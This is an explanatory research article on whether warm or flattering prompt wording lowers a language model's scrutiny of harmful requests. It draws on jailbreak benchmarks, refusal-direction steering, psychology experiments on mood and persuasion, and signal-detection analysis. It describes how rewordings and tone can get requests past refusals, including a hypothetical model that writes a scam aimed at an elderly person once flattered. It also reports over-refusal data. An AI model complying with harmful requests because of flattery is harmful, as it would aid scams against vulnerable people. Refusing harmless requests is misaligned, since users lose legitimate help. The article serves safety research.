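# Does positive emotional tone in a prompt reduce a language model's scrutiny of harmful requests?

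## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer written messages. Their developers train them to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, but whether a model refuses depends partly on how the request is worded. One part of the wording is prompt tone, the emotion a user's message expresses, apart from what it asks for. Psychologists have found that a good mood can make people examine a message less critically. This raises the question of whether a cheerful, warm or flattering prompt also makes a language model examine a harmful request less critically.

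Suppose a user asks a chat model to write a message that would trick an elderly stranger out of their savings. The model refuses when the prompt is only the request, in one flat sentence, but writes the message when the user adds a cheerful greeting and thanks for earlier help before the same words.

Chat models pick their words partly at random, so one pair of answers is weak evidence that the cheerful tone made the model less careful. Even if the pattern held over hundreds of requests, it might reflect leniency, a general readiness to say yes, with no change in scrutiny. Scrutiny is how well a judge, human or model, tells harmful or weak cases from sound ones. To show that scrutiny fell, an experimenter would also need to test harmless requests that resemble the scam request, such as one for a leaflet warning elderly people about the same trick, and find that the model separates the two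 kinds less well when the prompt is cheerful.

People discussing such cases often conflate three claims. The compliance claim is that friendly wording raises the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. The mood claim is that friendly wording puts the model into something like a good mood. The scrutiny claim is that such a state makes the model examine requests less carefully.

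These claims could each be true without the others. Friendly wording might raise compliance through vocabulary alone. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* that refusing and agreeing depend on a few characteristic words ("sorry" and "can't" for refusing, "sure" for agreeing), and that these words have an emotional tone. Anything that made a model favour cheerful words would then make "sure" more likely, however closely the model had examined the request. The mood claim could be true without any rise in compliance, since a model could take on the user's cheerful mood and still refuse, warmly. The scrutiny claim could be true of a state that researchers produce by intervening inside the model, even if no ordinary greeting produces that state.

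### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, most of it by human writers, and learns to predict what comes next. This already favours keeping track of emotion: a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out. (They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.)

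A pretrained model only continues text. In post-training, developers teach it to write the part of one character, usually an "AI Assistant", in conversation with a user. Much of post-training is preference tuning, in which human or AI raters compare possible answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

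Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers combine preference tuning with collections of safety examples and with red teaming, the deliberate attempt to draw harmful answers out of a model. The result is often a refusal mechanism: the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. A friendly prompt could in principle interfere with either step.

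The behaviour that training rewards has also changed over time. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the prompt seemed. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a scheme that penalises answers for violating its safety policies, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. In theory, tone can have more influence under the older scheme, because the outcome depends on the user's apparent intent and politeness can make that intent look innocent. Under the newer scheme, a user's tone should not change how safe the answer is, if the training works. OpenAI has also trained some models, including o1, to reason through its written safety policies before answering. Some of these models' scrutiny therefore takes the form of deliberation,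 which is written reasoning that researchers can read.

Some refusals come from separate filters that companies place around their models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model behind stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers, the programs that screen exchanges, will block some harmless uses as a precaution. A tone experiment on a public chat service may therefore measure the model, the filter or both.

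### Measuring refusals

The usual method is to send a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count what comes back. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and 110 with images, on subjects from cybercrime to harassment. Mazeika and colleagues score a model by the attack success rate, which is the name that studies of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) give to the compliance rate. For *N* prompts aimed at a harmful behaviour *y*,

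ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt *x*ᵢ, and *c* is a judge that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Clumsy attempts count. A malicious program full of bugs still scores 1, because the aim is to measure what the model will try to do, apart from how well it can do it. Dull details of the set-up matter too: under an older scoring method that searched for set phrases, changing the permitted length of the answer moved the rate by up to 30%. Comparing a cheerful rate from one study with a neutral rate from another is therefore close to worthless.

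*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses a more evenly spread set of unsafe requests, with ten in each of 44 categories. It counts an answer as fulfilment if it gives substantial content that directly assists with the request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical reminder. An answer that begins with "Sure" but offers nothing usable counts as a refusal. This rule is useful for studying tone because a cheerful tone in the answer alone does not count as fulfilment.

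Xie and colleagues also reworded all 440 requests in twenty ways. GPT-4o, then a leading model, fulfilled 30% of the plain versions, 49% of those with added technical terms and 90% of those with a logical appeal. Most of the eight models tested complied slightly less often when the request was phrased as a question. None of the twenty rewordings was meant to be warm or flattering, so these results don't show how tone affects compliance. They do suggest that its effect is hard to isolate, because a cheerful rewrite can easily turn a command into a question or add a justification, and either change can affect the compliance rate by itself.

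Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so a second language model usually judges them. Xie and colleagues collected about 7,000 human labels to test how reliable such judges are. They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (100 is perfect). A small model they trained for the job scored 81, GPT-4o with only instructions scored 79, and a simple search for refusal phrases scored 37.

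The judge can also introduce an error specific to tone experiments. If it reads the cheerful prompt along with the answer, the tone may affect the judge's verdict even when it has no effect on the model being tested. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), a study of models under pressure from users, avoids a similar problem by showing the judge the original harmful intent and the answer, without the added pressure. It counts answers that are uncertain or break down into repetition as neither refusal nor compliance, so a fall in refusals need not mean an equal rise in harmful help.

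A test made up only of harmful prompts cannot measure good judgement, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and the matching unsafe prompt asks about killing a person. Refusing a safe prompt is called over-refusal. The researchers sorted answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model declines and then helps anyway.

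Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. An unguarded Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6% of the safe prompts and complying with only one of the unsafe ones. Neither Llama 2's strictness nor Mistral's permissiveness is scrutiny in the sense used here, and only testing safe and unsafe prompts together shows this. Developers still report results for safe and harmful requests separately. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

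### Two dimensions of emotion

"Positive tone" covers quite different emotions, which psychologists commonly sort by valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Excitement and calmness are pleasant, while anxiety and sadness are unpleasant. Excitement and anxiety are high in arousal, and the other two are low. *Studying exercise-induced affect in older adults* places the four emotions this way on the circumplex, a standard model that arranges emotions around a circle. Sun and colleagues put both valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to +1 in their work on language models.

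The psychological term "positive affect" can mislead because it sometimes combines pleasantness with activation. *There is no happiness in positive affect* explains that a later version of the circumplex rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so "positive affect" runs from excited to sluggish. Prompts can also combine the two. A message full of exclamation marks and delight is high on both, while a quiet word of thanks is pleasant and calm. If an experiment uses only excited praise and compliance goes up, the result cannot show whether pleasantness or activation caused the increase.

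### Looking inside the model

Counting answers also cannot show whether a model detected the harm in a request before it complied. To investigate this, researchers examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it turns input text into output text. One can picture the activations at a given word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, an explainer from a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, compares these directions to rulers, because the point's position along a direction measures how strongly the model represents a concept. An emotion vector is a direction that represents an emotion concept, which researchers extract from the model's activations on text about that emotion.

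A reading on the ruler may rise together with a behaviour without causing it. To test for cause, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

*x* stands for the activations, *v* for the direction and α for the strength of the push. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 openly available chat models. They found a direction tied to refusal in each model. When they added this direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

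Recognising harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside these models. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers, the last stages of the computation. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the signal of harm is still present. If a cheerful prompt suppressed only the refusal direction, the model would comply more often while still recognising the harm, and "less scrutiny" would be a poor description of the effect.

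Steering alone cannot establish the mood claim, because the experimenter chooses α and can push the activations further than any greeting would. A steering result shows how a representation can affect behaviour. A separate measurement has to show that a friendly message moves the same representation in the same direction, and far enough to have that effect.

"Something like a good mood" here means only that friendly wording shifts the model's activations towards pleasant emotions as it prepares its answer. A person's mood lasts, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries a lasting emotional state in its activations. They found activations that track the emotion relevant to the current text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* stresses that these findings do not show whether the model feels anything.

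The human finding carries over only if a friendly prompt changes how the model represents its own emotion, not just how it represents the user's. That change must then make the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than only making agreeable words more likely, and the model must fulfill more harmful requests as a result.

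## Good mood and critical scrutiny in people

The claim that happy people check less comes mainly from persuasion experiments of the 1980s. Its best-known version began with two German diploma students, Herbert Bless and Gerd Bohner, who expected sad people to judge arguments poorly because an unexplained bad mood would keep them busy wondering about its cause. Schwarz and Clore (2003), in *Mood as Information*, recall the surprise when only the sad participants turned out to have weighed the arguments.

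### The argument-quality test

Suppose a cheerful audience agrees with a speech more than a gloomy one does. One speech cannot show whether the cheerful listeners missed the holes in it or were only more lenient. The argument-quality test therefore uses two speeches for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. Each participant hears only one of them, and the experimenter compares the averages:

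gap = agreement after strong arguments − agreement after weak arguments

Listeners who examine the content agree much more with a strong speech than with a weak one. Leniency raises agreement with both speeches without changing this gap. If a good mood reduces scrutiny, the gap should shrink, and happy listeners may even agree *less* than others with the strong speech, because they don't notice its quality.

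*Mood and persuasion* (Bless, Bohner and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 162 female students. A review with the same main title, by Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), gives the details. In the first experiment, 87 students spent 15 minutes writing a vivid account of a pleasant or unpleasant life event, supposedly to help construct a questionnaire. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they heard a tape arguing for higher student services fees. The experimenters told some students that this study was about language comprehension, so that nothing prompted them to judge the arguments.

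In this language group, happy students' approval of the increase averaged 4.6 after strong arguments and 4.7 after weak ones, on a scale from 1 to 9. Unhappy students averaged 5.4 and 3.0. Students who had heard no tape averaged 3.3, so the weak arguments raised approval among happy students but barely changed it among unhappy ones. The thoughts students wrote down afterwards showed the same pattern. Among unhappy students, 31% of thoughts were favourable after strong arguments and 6% after weak ones, compared with 14% and 16% among happy students.

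The experimenters then asked everyone directly how good the arguments were. Happy and unhappy students gave the same ratings, about 6.0 for the strong arguments and 3.5 for the weak. This counts against the idea that happiness made students more lenient, since happy students with lower standards should have rated the weak arguments higher. It also shows that the happy students could still tell good arguments from bad but had failed to use that ability when forming an opinion. The nearest parallel would be a language model that identifies a request as harmful and fulfils it anyway.

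The result changed when the experimenters told students beforehand to evaluate the arguments. Happy students then recommended a fee of about 54 marks after the strong arguments and 48 after the weak ones, a smaller gap than the unhappy students' recommendations of about 59 and 46. In the second experiment, half of the 75 students did sums while the tape played. This eliminated the advantage of strong arguments among the unhappy students but made no difference to the happy ones, who presumably weren't examining the arguments to begin with.

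These moods were mild. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), the "good mood" students in the first experiment averaged 7.0 and the "bad mood" students averaged 6.1, still above the midpoint of 5. The experiment had no neutral-mood group, so it is unclear whether the pleasant memory lowered scrutiny or the unpleasant one raised it.

Mackie and Worth (1989) compared people in a good mood with people in a neutral mood. The good mood came from a small cash win in one experiment and a television comedy clip in the other. Participants then read strong or weak arguments for a position they disagreed with. Some had only enough time to read the text once, and others could take as long as they liked. With limited time, people in a neutral mood responded to the quality of the arguments, but people in a good mood did not. With unlimited time, people in a good mood read for longer than people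 in a neutral mood, and the two groups no longer differed in their response to argument quality. The pattern was the same for both ways of producing the mood and both topics.

The timing of the mood matters too. Bless, Mackie and Schwarz produced the mood either before the message or afterwards, just before participants gave their opinion. As Schwarz and colleagues report, the late mood had the opposite effect:

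| Experiment | Mood | Approval after strong arguments | Approval after weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bless and colleagues, mood before message | Good | 4.6 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
| | Bad | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Timing experiment, mood before message | Good | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| | Bad | 4.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Timing experiment, mood after message | Good | 5.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| | Bad | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

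People who heard the message in a neutral mood and then became happy distinguished strong from weak arguments more sharply than people who became unhappy. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that happy people make less effort at either stage. While listening, they pay less attention to the details. When giving an opinion, they rely on a ready-made summary such as "those were good arguments", and summaries tend to produce more extreme opinions than details do. A follow-up experiment supported this explanation. Happy participants distinguished strong from weak arguments if they had earlier judged the overall quality of the message, but hardly at all if they had earlier counted the arguments. So even within this line of work, a good mood reduces scrutiny only when people are already in it as the message arrives.

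### Why a good mood might reduce scrutiny

Four explanations compete, and they disagree about when the effect should vanish or reverse.

Schwarz and Clore's mood-as-information account grew out of experiments on a different judgement, people's satisfaction with their own lives. For their 1983 paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, they had 61 undergraduates describe a happy or sad event in a soundproofed room. They told some students that the room tended to make people feel depressed, and others that it tended to make people feel elated. In a second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported more satisfaction with life on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people judge their satisfaction partly by how they feel at the moment, and disregard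 the feeling once they notice that it has an irrelevant cause.

Retellings often omit that, in both experiments, the explanation changed only the answers of people in a bad mood. People in a good mood reported being just as satisfied after someone had pointed out the sunshine.

The 1983 experiments also did not examine scrutiny. Schwarz extended the idea to scrutiny in 1990 to explain Bless and Bohner's unexpected result. People usually feel bad when something threatens them or has gone wrong, and good otherwise. A bad mood can therefore signal that a situation needs careful thought, and a good mood that it is safe to rely on habits and rules of thumb. If this is right, a good mood should stop affecting scrutiny once a person traces it to something irrelevant.

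Sinclair, Mark and Clore tested that prediction in 1994. They approached students on pleasant or unpleasant days and played them strong or weak arguments for compulsory final examinations. The quality of the arguments affected the students' attitudes only on unpleasant days. When the experimenters first drew attention to the weather, argument quality affected attitudes on pleasant days too. This attribution result bears on scrutiny and, unlike the one from 1983, applied to people in a good mood.

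Mackie and Worth proposed that happiness reduces people's capacity to think about a message. Pleasant memories are plentiful and closely linked, so a good mood may bring up many thoughts that compete with the message. Happy people would then be willing to examine an argument but less able to do so. Extra time should help them, as it did in Mackie and Worth's experiments, but just telling them to pay attention should not.

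Yet an instruction did help in Bless and colleagues' experiment, where the tape ran at a fixed speed and gave nobody extra listening time. Schwarz and colleagues also point out that letting people read for as long as they like may hint that the experimenter wants a considered answer, in which case the extra time worked as an instruction. But the instruction may also have worked by adding time, since Bless's students could have taken longer to think before answering. Later research has weakened the capacity account. The review *Affective Ingredients* concludes that positive feelings may leave mental capacity intact or even increase it. In a 1996 experiment by Bless, Clore and colleagues, happy people relied more on their general knowledge of how familiar events usually go, but did better than sad people on a second task done at the same time, which is hard to explain if a good mood uses up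 mental capacity.

**Protecting the mood.** Isen and colleagues had suggested in the 1970s and 1980s that happy people avoid mental effort that might spoil their mood. Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995) predicted more specifically that happy people would avoid thinking about a depressing message and welcome thinking about an uplifting one. In their experiments, happy participants scrutinised an uplifting message more than sad participants did, and a depressing message less. Neither of the accounts above predicts the greater scrutiny of the uplifting message, because both treat a good mood as a reason for less scrutiny whatever the message is about. If mood protection is the main mechanism, the effect depends heavily on the request. A happy person might avoid thinking through a request to help swindle a pensioner because it is unpleasant to think about, but would not have that reason to avoid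 a request that makes the harmful act sound like fun.

Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore proposed in *The affective control of thought* (2014) that good and bad moods are not tied to fixed styles of thinking. According to a related review, *Affect-as-information about processing styles*, positive feelings encourage whatever way of thinking is dominant at the time, and negative feelings discourage it. On this account, happy people skim in most experiments because people usually skim dull messages, such as one about student fees. Someone who is already thinking critically should become more critical when happy.

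The approval account would explain why the instruction to evaluate arguments restored the happy students' scrutiny, but it fits the size of the effect less well. If happiness encourages critical thinking that is already under way, the instructed happy students should have discriminated most between strong and weak arguments. Their recommended fees differed by about 6 marks between the two, while the instructed unhappy students' fees differed by about 14. With around ten students per group, this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that the approval account needs support from experiments designed to test it, not just a reinterpretation of the old results.

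### Lies, false memories and favours

Judging whether someone is lying is closer than student fees to assessing a harmful request, because the listener has to decide whether to trust a person who may have bad intentions. In 2008 Forgas and East showed happy, neutral and sad participants videotaped interviews with people who denied a theft, some truthfully and some not. Happy participants were more trusting, while sad participants were more sceptical and caught more of the liars.

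Catching more liars is weak evidence of scrutiny by itself, because a judge who distrusts everyone would also catch more of them, just as a model that refuses every prompt would refuse all the harmful ones. But the sad judges also did better in Forgas and East's analysis of hits and false alarms, which suggests that the judges differed in scrutiny as well as trust. Much of this evidence depends on the comparison with sadness, so it supports the claim that sad people detect lies better more directly than the claim that cheering people up makes them worse at it.

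Park and Banaji (2000) tried to separate the two kinds of error. They asked participants in happy, neutral or sad moods to remember whether particular names had appeared as, for example, criminals or politicians. Some names suggested a Black person and others a white person. Happy participants were worse at distinguishing the names they had seen in a category from those they had not. They were also more willing to say yes when a name fitted a stereotype. Sad participants were as accurate as neutral ones and more cautious about saying yes. A good mood therefore both reduced scrutiny and increased leniency. However, the task tested memory and did not involve deciding whether to refuse a request.

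For actual requests, the best-known experiments are by Isen and Levin (1972). In one, some people using a public telephone found a dime that the experimenters had left in the coin return. When a passer-by then dropped a folder of papers, 14 of the 16 people who had found a dime helped pick them up, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Differences that large are rare in psychology, and when Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) repeated the procedure, they found no reliable effect of the dime.

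The less famous experiment in Isen and Levin's paper is more relevant to harm. In a library, an experimenter gave cookies to some of 52 male students. A second experimenter then asked each student to volunteer for a study, either as a helper or in a role that involved distracting other students, who might find it annoying. Of the students given cookies, 69% agreed to help, compared with 50% of those without. For the distracting role, 31% of the students given cookies agreed, compared with 64% of those without. A good mood seems to have made the students kinder, and therefore less willing to bother someone. With about 13 students in each group, the result is weak evidence against the idea that happy people agree to any request.

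In an experiment described by Schwarz and colleagues, Bohner tested whether a good mood makes people less sensitive to the quality of a reason. Some of the 52 users of a public telephone in a German city found a one-mark coin, meant to improve their mood, and the others did not. A woman then asked to make her call first, either explaining that her boss would be in his office for only five more minutes or giving no plausible reason. Overall compliance was similar with the coin (63%) and without it (66%). Among people who had found no coin, 92% agreed when she gave a plausible reason and 39% when she did not. Among those who had found one, the figures were 75% and 50%. People who found the coin thus agreed somewhat more often to the poor request and somewhat less often to the good one, as reduced scrutiny would predict. But this difference between the two moods fell short of statistical significance,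 so the pattern is only suggestive.

In a later experiment, Bohner and three colleagues changed the moods of 64 people by giving them fake good or bad results on a vocational aptitude test. While each person waited in a hallway for what they thought was the next study, a stranger asked for a donation to help disabled students. The money would go either to wheelchair ramps, a strong cause, or to a separate library for disabled students, a weak one. When the stranger's list of donors showed only two names, 88% of the unhappy people gave to the ramps and 25% to the library. Everyone in the happy groups gave, whatever the cause. With 19 names on the list, unhappy people gave to both causes equally often, so even the apparently careful group followed other donors when the list was long.

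That last result complicates the idea that sadness makes people more critical. Schwarz and colleagues propose that people in a bad mood use all the information they can find, including other people's behaviour when the message itself contains little. In this experiment, that left them more open than happy people to a form of social pressure. However, the groups had only about eight people each, so 25% amounts to two donors.

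### When a good mood helps people listen

Another group of studies reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. People tend to reject information that threatens them, such as a warning about a habit they enjoy, and a good mood seems to make such information easier to bear. *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs* (Ma, Mo and Gal, 2021) reviews earlier experiments of this kind. In one, smokers who recalled pleasant events before reading about the dangers of smoking accepted the information more readily than smokers who recalled unpleasant ones. In another, a better mood led heavy caffeine consumers to think more about caffeine's possible harms.

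In their first study, Ma and colleagues asked 262 undergraduates about online piracy. Most students first answered questions about whether they had ever downloaded pirated software or music, and nearly all of them had. All the students then read a message describing piracy as unethical. Students who had answered the questions rated their agreement with anti-piracy statements at 4.37 on a nine-point scale, lower than the 5.22 among students who had not. Agreement was higher, at 5.54, among students who answered the questions and then wrote about waking up to a sunny Saturday after a week of rain.

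The piracy study used a single message, so it doesn't show whether happier students took in the moral point or simply became more agreeable. The caffeine study is stronger evidence because it found more thinking about the risks. It is also relevant to harmful requests, because scrutinizing a request partly consists of facing an unpleasant possibility, such as that a friendly person wants to hurt someone or that helping would make one responsible. A good mood could help with that by making unpleasant information easier to face. However, the people in these studies had a personal interest in the facts about their own health, whereas a stranger's request seldom gives the listener such a reason to look closely.

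### How large and how reliable the effect is

The effect in the original experiments was large: people in one mood showed a gap of more than two points on a nine-point scale, while people in a mildly different mood showed none. By 1990 several laboratories had reported the pattern, and Schwarz and colleagues called it robust, though their own experiments were prominent in the literature they were reviewing. Experiments with groups of about ten people can also easily exaggerate an effect. Psychologists at the time did not register their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance, so nobody can tell how many experiments failed to find the effect and went unpublished.

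Later results are mixed. Hughes (2006), in *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal*, modelled an experiment on Bless and colleagues' first one. It had 183 participants and compared neutral and negative moods, using strong and weak messages in favour of a compulsory statistics course. People in a neutral mood noticed that the strong message was stronger, but people in a negative mood did not. The mood-as-information account predicts that a bad mood should sharpen this distinction. Hughes had no happy group, so the result doesn't show what happiness does, but it is some evidence against the account that explains why happiness should matter.

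*Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change* (Martinie, Almecija and colleagues, 2017) compared positive, neutral and negative moods in 116 students, who watched film clips and then wrote an essay against their own opinion. Choosing to write such an essay usually shifts people's opinions towards the position it argues. The shift was about the same in the positive and neutral groups (2.00 and 1.82 points) and smaller in the negative group (1.00). The study tested self-persuasion and did not compare responses to strong and weak arguments, but it illustrates the recurring problem that a difference between happy and sad people may be due entirely to sadness. Also, the clips meant to put students in a good mood left them feeling no better than when they arrived.

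Sorting moods into good and bad may be too coarse. *Influences of Happy, Sad and Angry Moods on the Processing of Persuasive Communication* describes an experiment in which 64 people saw strong or weak arguments for adding fluoride to drinking water. Argument quality influenced angry people most and happy people least, with sad people in between. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant but differ in arousal, so valence alone cannot explain this order. Pleasant emotions may also differ in their effects, so findings about people who have just watched a comedy may not apply to people who feel calm and grateful.

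Some evidence suggests that happy people respond more strongly than sad people to errors in what they read. Verhees, Chwilla and colleagues (2015), in *Contributions of emotional state and attention to the processing of syntactic agreement*, recorded the brain activity of 32 women as they read sentences with and without grammatical errors. When the women were asked to look for such errors, the brain's usual response to them was smaller after sad film clips than after happy ones. Verhees and colleagues suggest that happy readers rely more on the expectation that sentences will be correct, so that an error stands out, rather than that they read more carefully. Noticing that something is wrong is different from reasoning about whether it matters, and mood may affect the two differently.

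Later research has also cast doubt on the telephone experiment on sunny and rainy days. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* lists several studies that tested how much passing moods influence reports of life satisfaction. In one of them, Lucas and Lawless (2013) used answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. This weakens the most famous evidence that people treat a mood caused by the weather as information about their lives, but it doesn't refute the claim about scrutiny, which rests on other experiments.

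The evidence supports a narrow effect. A good mood can make people less likely to examine a message they have no special reason to examine, if the mood comes before the message and the message doesn't promise to be enjoyable. Telling people to judge the arguments reduces or removes the effect, and giving them enough time can do the same. There is no reliable estimate of the effect's size outside the conditions of the early experiments.

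### A friendly request is a different manipulation

Schwarz and colleagues open their review with children who say nice things to their father before asking him for a favour, but no one in this literature tested that situation. Experimenters used memories, film clips, coins, cookies, test results and the weather to vary people's moods, and took care to make the source of the mood look unrelated to the message. They did this because, if the speaker had produced the good mood, any effect on the listener might have come from liking the speaker rather than from the mood itself.

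A compliment from someone making a request may improve the listener's mood, but it also suggests that the speaker means well and makes the listener feel slightly obliged to say yes. Liking and praise can persuade without any change of mood. Praise can also backfire, because a listener who notices that it came just before the request may become more suspicious than they would have been without it.

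The mood-as-information account gives another reason for caution. It holds that a mood influences unrelated judgements when people overlook its source, and the source of a compliment is hard to overlook. Schwarz and Clore similarly distinguish moods, whose causes usually go unnoticed, from emotions such as anger, which are about something in particular and are less likely to affect judgements of other things. On this view, pleasure at a compliment should mostly affect what the listener thinks of the person who gave it. That could still lower scrutiny if people check a trusted person's requests less carefully, but the cause would be trust rather than mood.

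To find out what friendliness does, one person would have to make both good and bad requests, warmly to some listeners and neutrally to others. The donation experiment comes closest to this test, because its participants had just received good news about their abilities. But the experimenter delivered that news, and a stranger made the request.

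## Telling lower scrutiny from greater leniency

Such an experiment takes little effort with language models, because a researcher can send the same good and bad requests thousands of times in warm and neutral tones. But the results are easy to misread, because greater leniency and lower scrutiny can both raise the compliance rate.

### Signal detection applied to refusal

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate leniency from lower scrutiny, as Park and Banaji did in their memory experiment. Applied to refusal, the theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when that amount passes a threshold. Harmful requests usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. Lower scrutiny increases the overlap, while greater leniency raises the threshold.

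The calculation needs the share of harmful requests that the model refuses (*H*) and the share of harmless requests that it refuses (*F*).

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one, measured in standard deviations of the evidence. The criterion, *c*, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive *c* means the model leans towards complying.

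Here is an invented example with two possible effects of a warm tone:

| Tone | Harmful requests refused (*H*) | Harmless requests refused (*F*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Warm, case A (leniency) | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Warm, case B (lost scrutiny) | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

In both cases, the compliance rate on harmful requests doubles from 10% to 20%, so a study that used only harmful requests would report the same result for each. In case A, the model also refuses fewer harmless requests, and it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as before. In case B, it also refuses twice as many harmless requests.

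Subtracting *F* from *H* directly would make pure leniency look like a small loss of scrutiny, because the difference falls from 80 points in the neutral tone to about 76 in case A. In case B it falls to 60. Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, and *z* corrects for that.

Both kinds of change appear in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should and compares successive generations of models. From one DeepSeek generation to the next, *d*′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was readier to act but no worse at telling when it should. GPT-5.5 was also readier to act than GPT-5.4, but it was better at telling when it should (*d*′ of 1.78 against 1.37).

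Changes in wording seem to affect mainly the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when the instructions stressed refusal than when they stressed answering (average *c* of 0.30 against 0.55). Differences in *d*′ were smaller, such as 2.46 against 2.25, and their direction varied from model to model. The study didn't vary the tone of users' requests, but its results make greater leniency a better first guess than lower scrutiny when a change of tone changes a refusal rate.

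Even a fall in *d*′ would not establish that scrutiny had fallen. As Gupta and Tanwisuth point out, *d*′ measures how well a model's refusals separate the requests, which may differ from how well the model recognises harm. If a warm tone raised the chance of "sure" much more for some requests than for others, regardless of harm, *d*′ would fall even though the model recognised as much harm as before. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If it doesn't, a change in the threshold alone can alter *d*′.

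Test prompts that models almost never refuse also make *d*′ unreliable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refuse only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's prompts. With 250 harmless prompts, going from one refusal to three would lower *d*′ by about 0.4, and zero refusals would make it infinite. Researchers usually avoid the infinite value by adding half a refusal to the count and one prompt to the total, but this doesn't replace the missing information. Tone experiments need borderline prompts that a model sometimes refuses, and these are scarce. The same study screened 7,664 prompts on six models, then retried the harmless ones that each model had refused. Only 9 to 144 of these per model were sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

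### How tone studies can mislead

A language model asked to make a harmful request friendlier may also soften the request itself, for example by replacing a blunt verb with a euphemism. The model under test then faces a milder request. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that rewriting a text to change its sentiment also changed features such as length and grammar. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typing errors. The paper corrects for this by rewriting the text, rewriting the result back to the original sentiment, and comparing the two rewrites, so that both have the same corrections. This cancels only changes that happen in both directions, which probably excludes softening, because a neutral rewrite of a euphemism may well keep the euphemism.

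Putting a sentence in front of an unchanged request, as *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety* does, is safer than rewriting the request. Some studies, such as *Say It Differently* (2025), use both fixed templates and free rewrites.

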